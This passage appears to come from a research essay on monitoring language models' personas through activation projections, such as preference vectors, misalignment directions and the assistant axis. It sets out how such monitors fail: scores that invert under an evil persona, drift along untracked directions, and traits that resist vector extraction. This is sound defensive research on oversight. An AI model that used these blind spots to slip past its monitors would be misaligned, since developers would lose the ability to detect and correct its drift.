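Monitoring by projection is reliable only if a given score always means the same thing. The preference vector failed this condition when Gemma was playing an evil character, because harmful tasks then scored higher than harmless ones. A monitor that treated high scores as a good sign would have approved choices it should have flagged. A developer could check each probe under several personas before relying on it, but the monitor needs to catch personas the developer didn't expect.

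A monitor can also miss a change by tracking the wrong direction. In OLMo, the misalignment directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, so a model could move a long way along one with little change in its projection on the other. The assistant axis picks up more kinds of change because it measures any departure from the model's usual character, but a monitor using it would also flag harmless role-play, such as a model playing a pirate.

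For some traits, the usual extraction method produces no vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector from a related fine-tuned model can be used instead. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the trait, and a developer who assumes otherwise could leave the most heavily suppressed traits unmonitored.

There is little evidence on how well persona monitoring works in deployed models. Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and used simulated users, and they describe real-time monitoring and the use of capping in products as future work. Research on monitoring for misuse has produced more practical results. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, reports that combining probes with a classifier can make this monitoring much cheaper and reduce errors. Misuse is probably easier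 to monitor because a developer can collect many clear examples of harmful requests but may have no examples of how its own model will drift.
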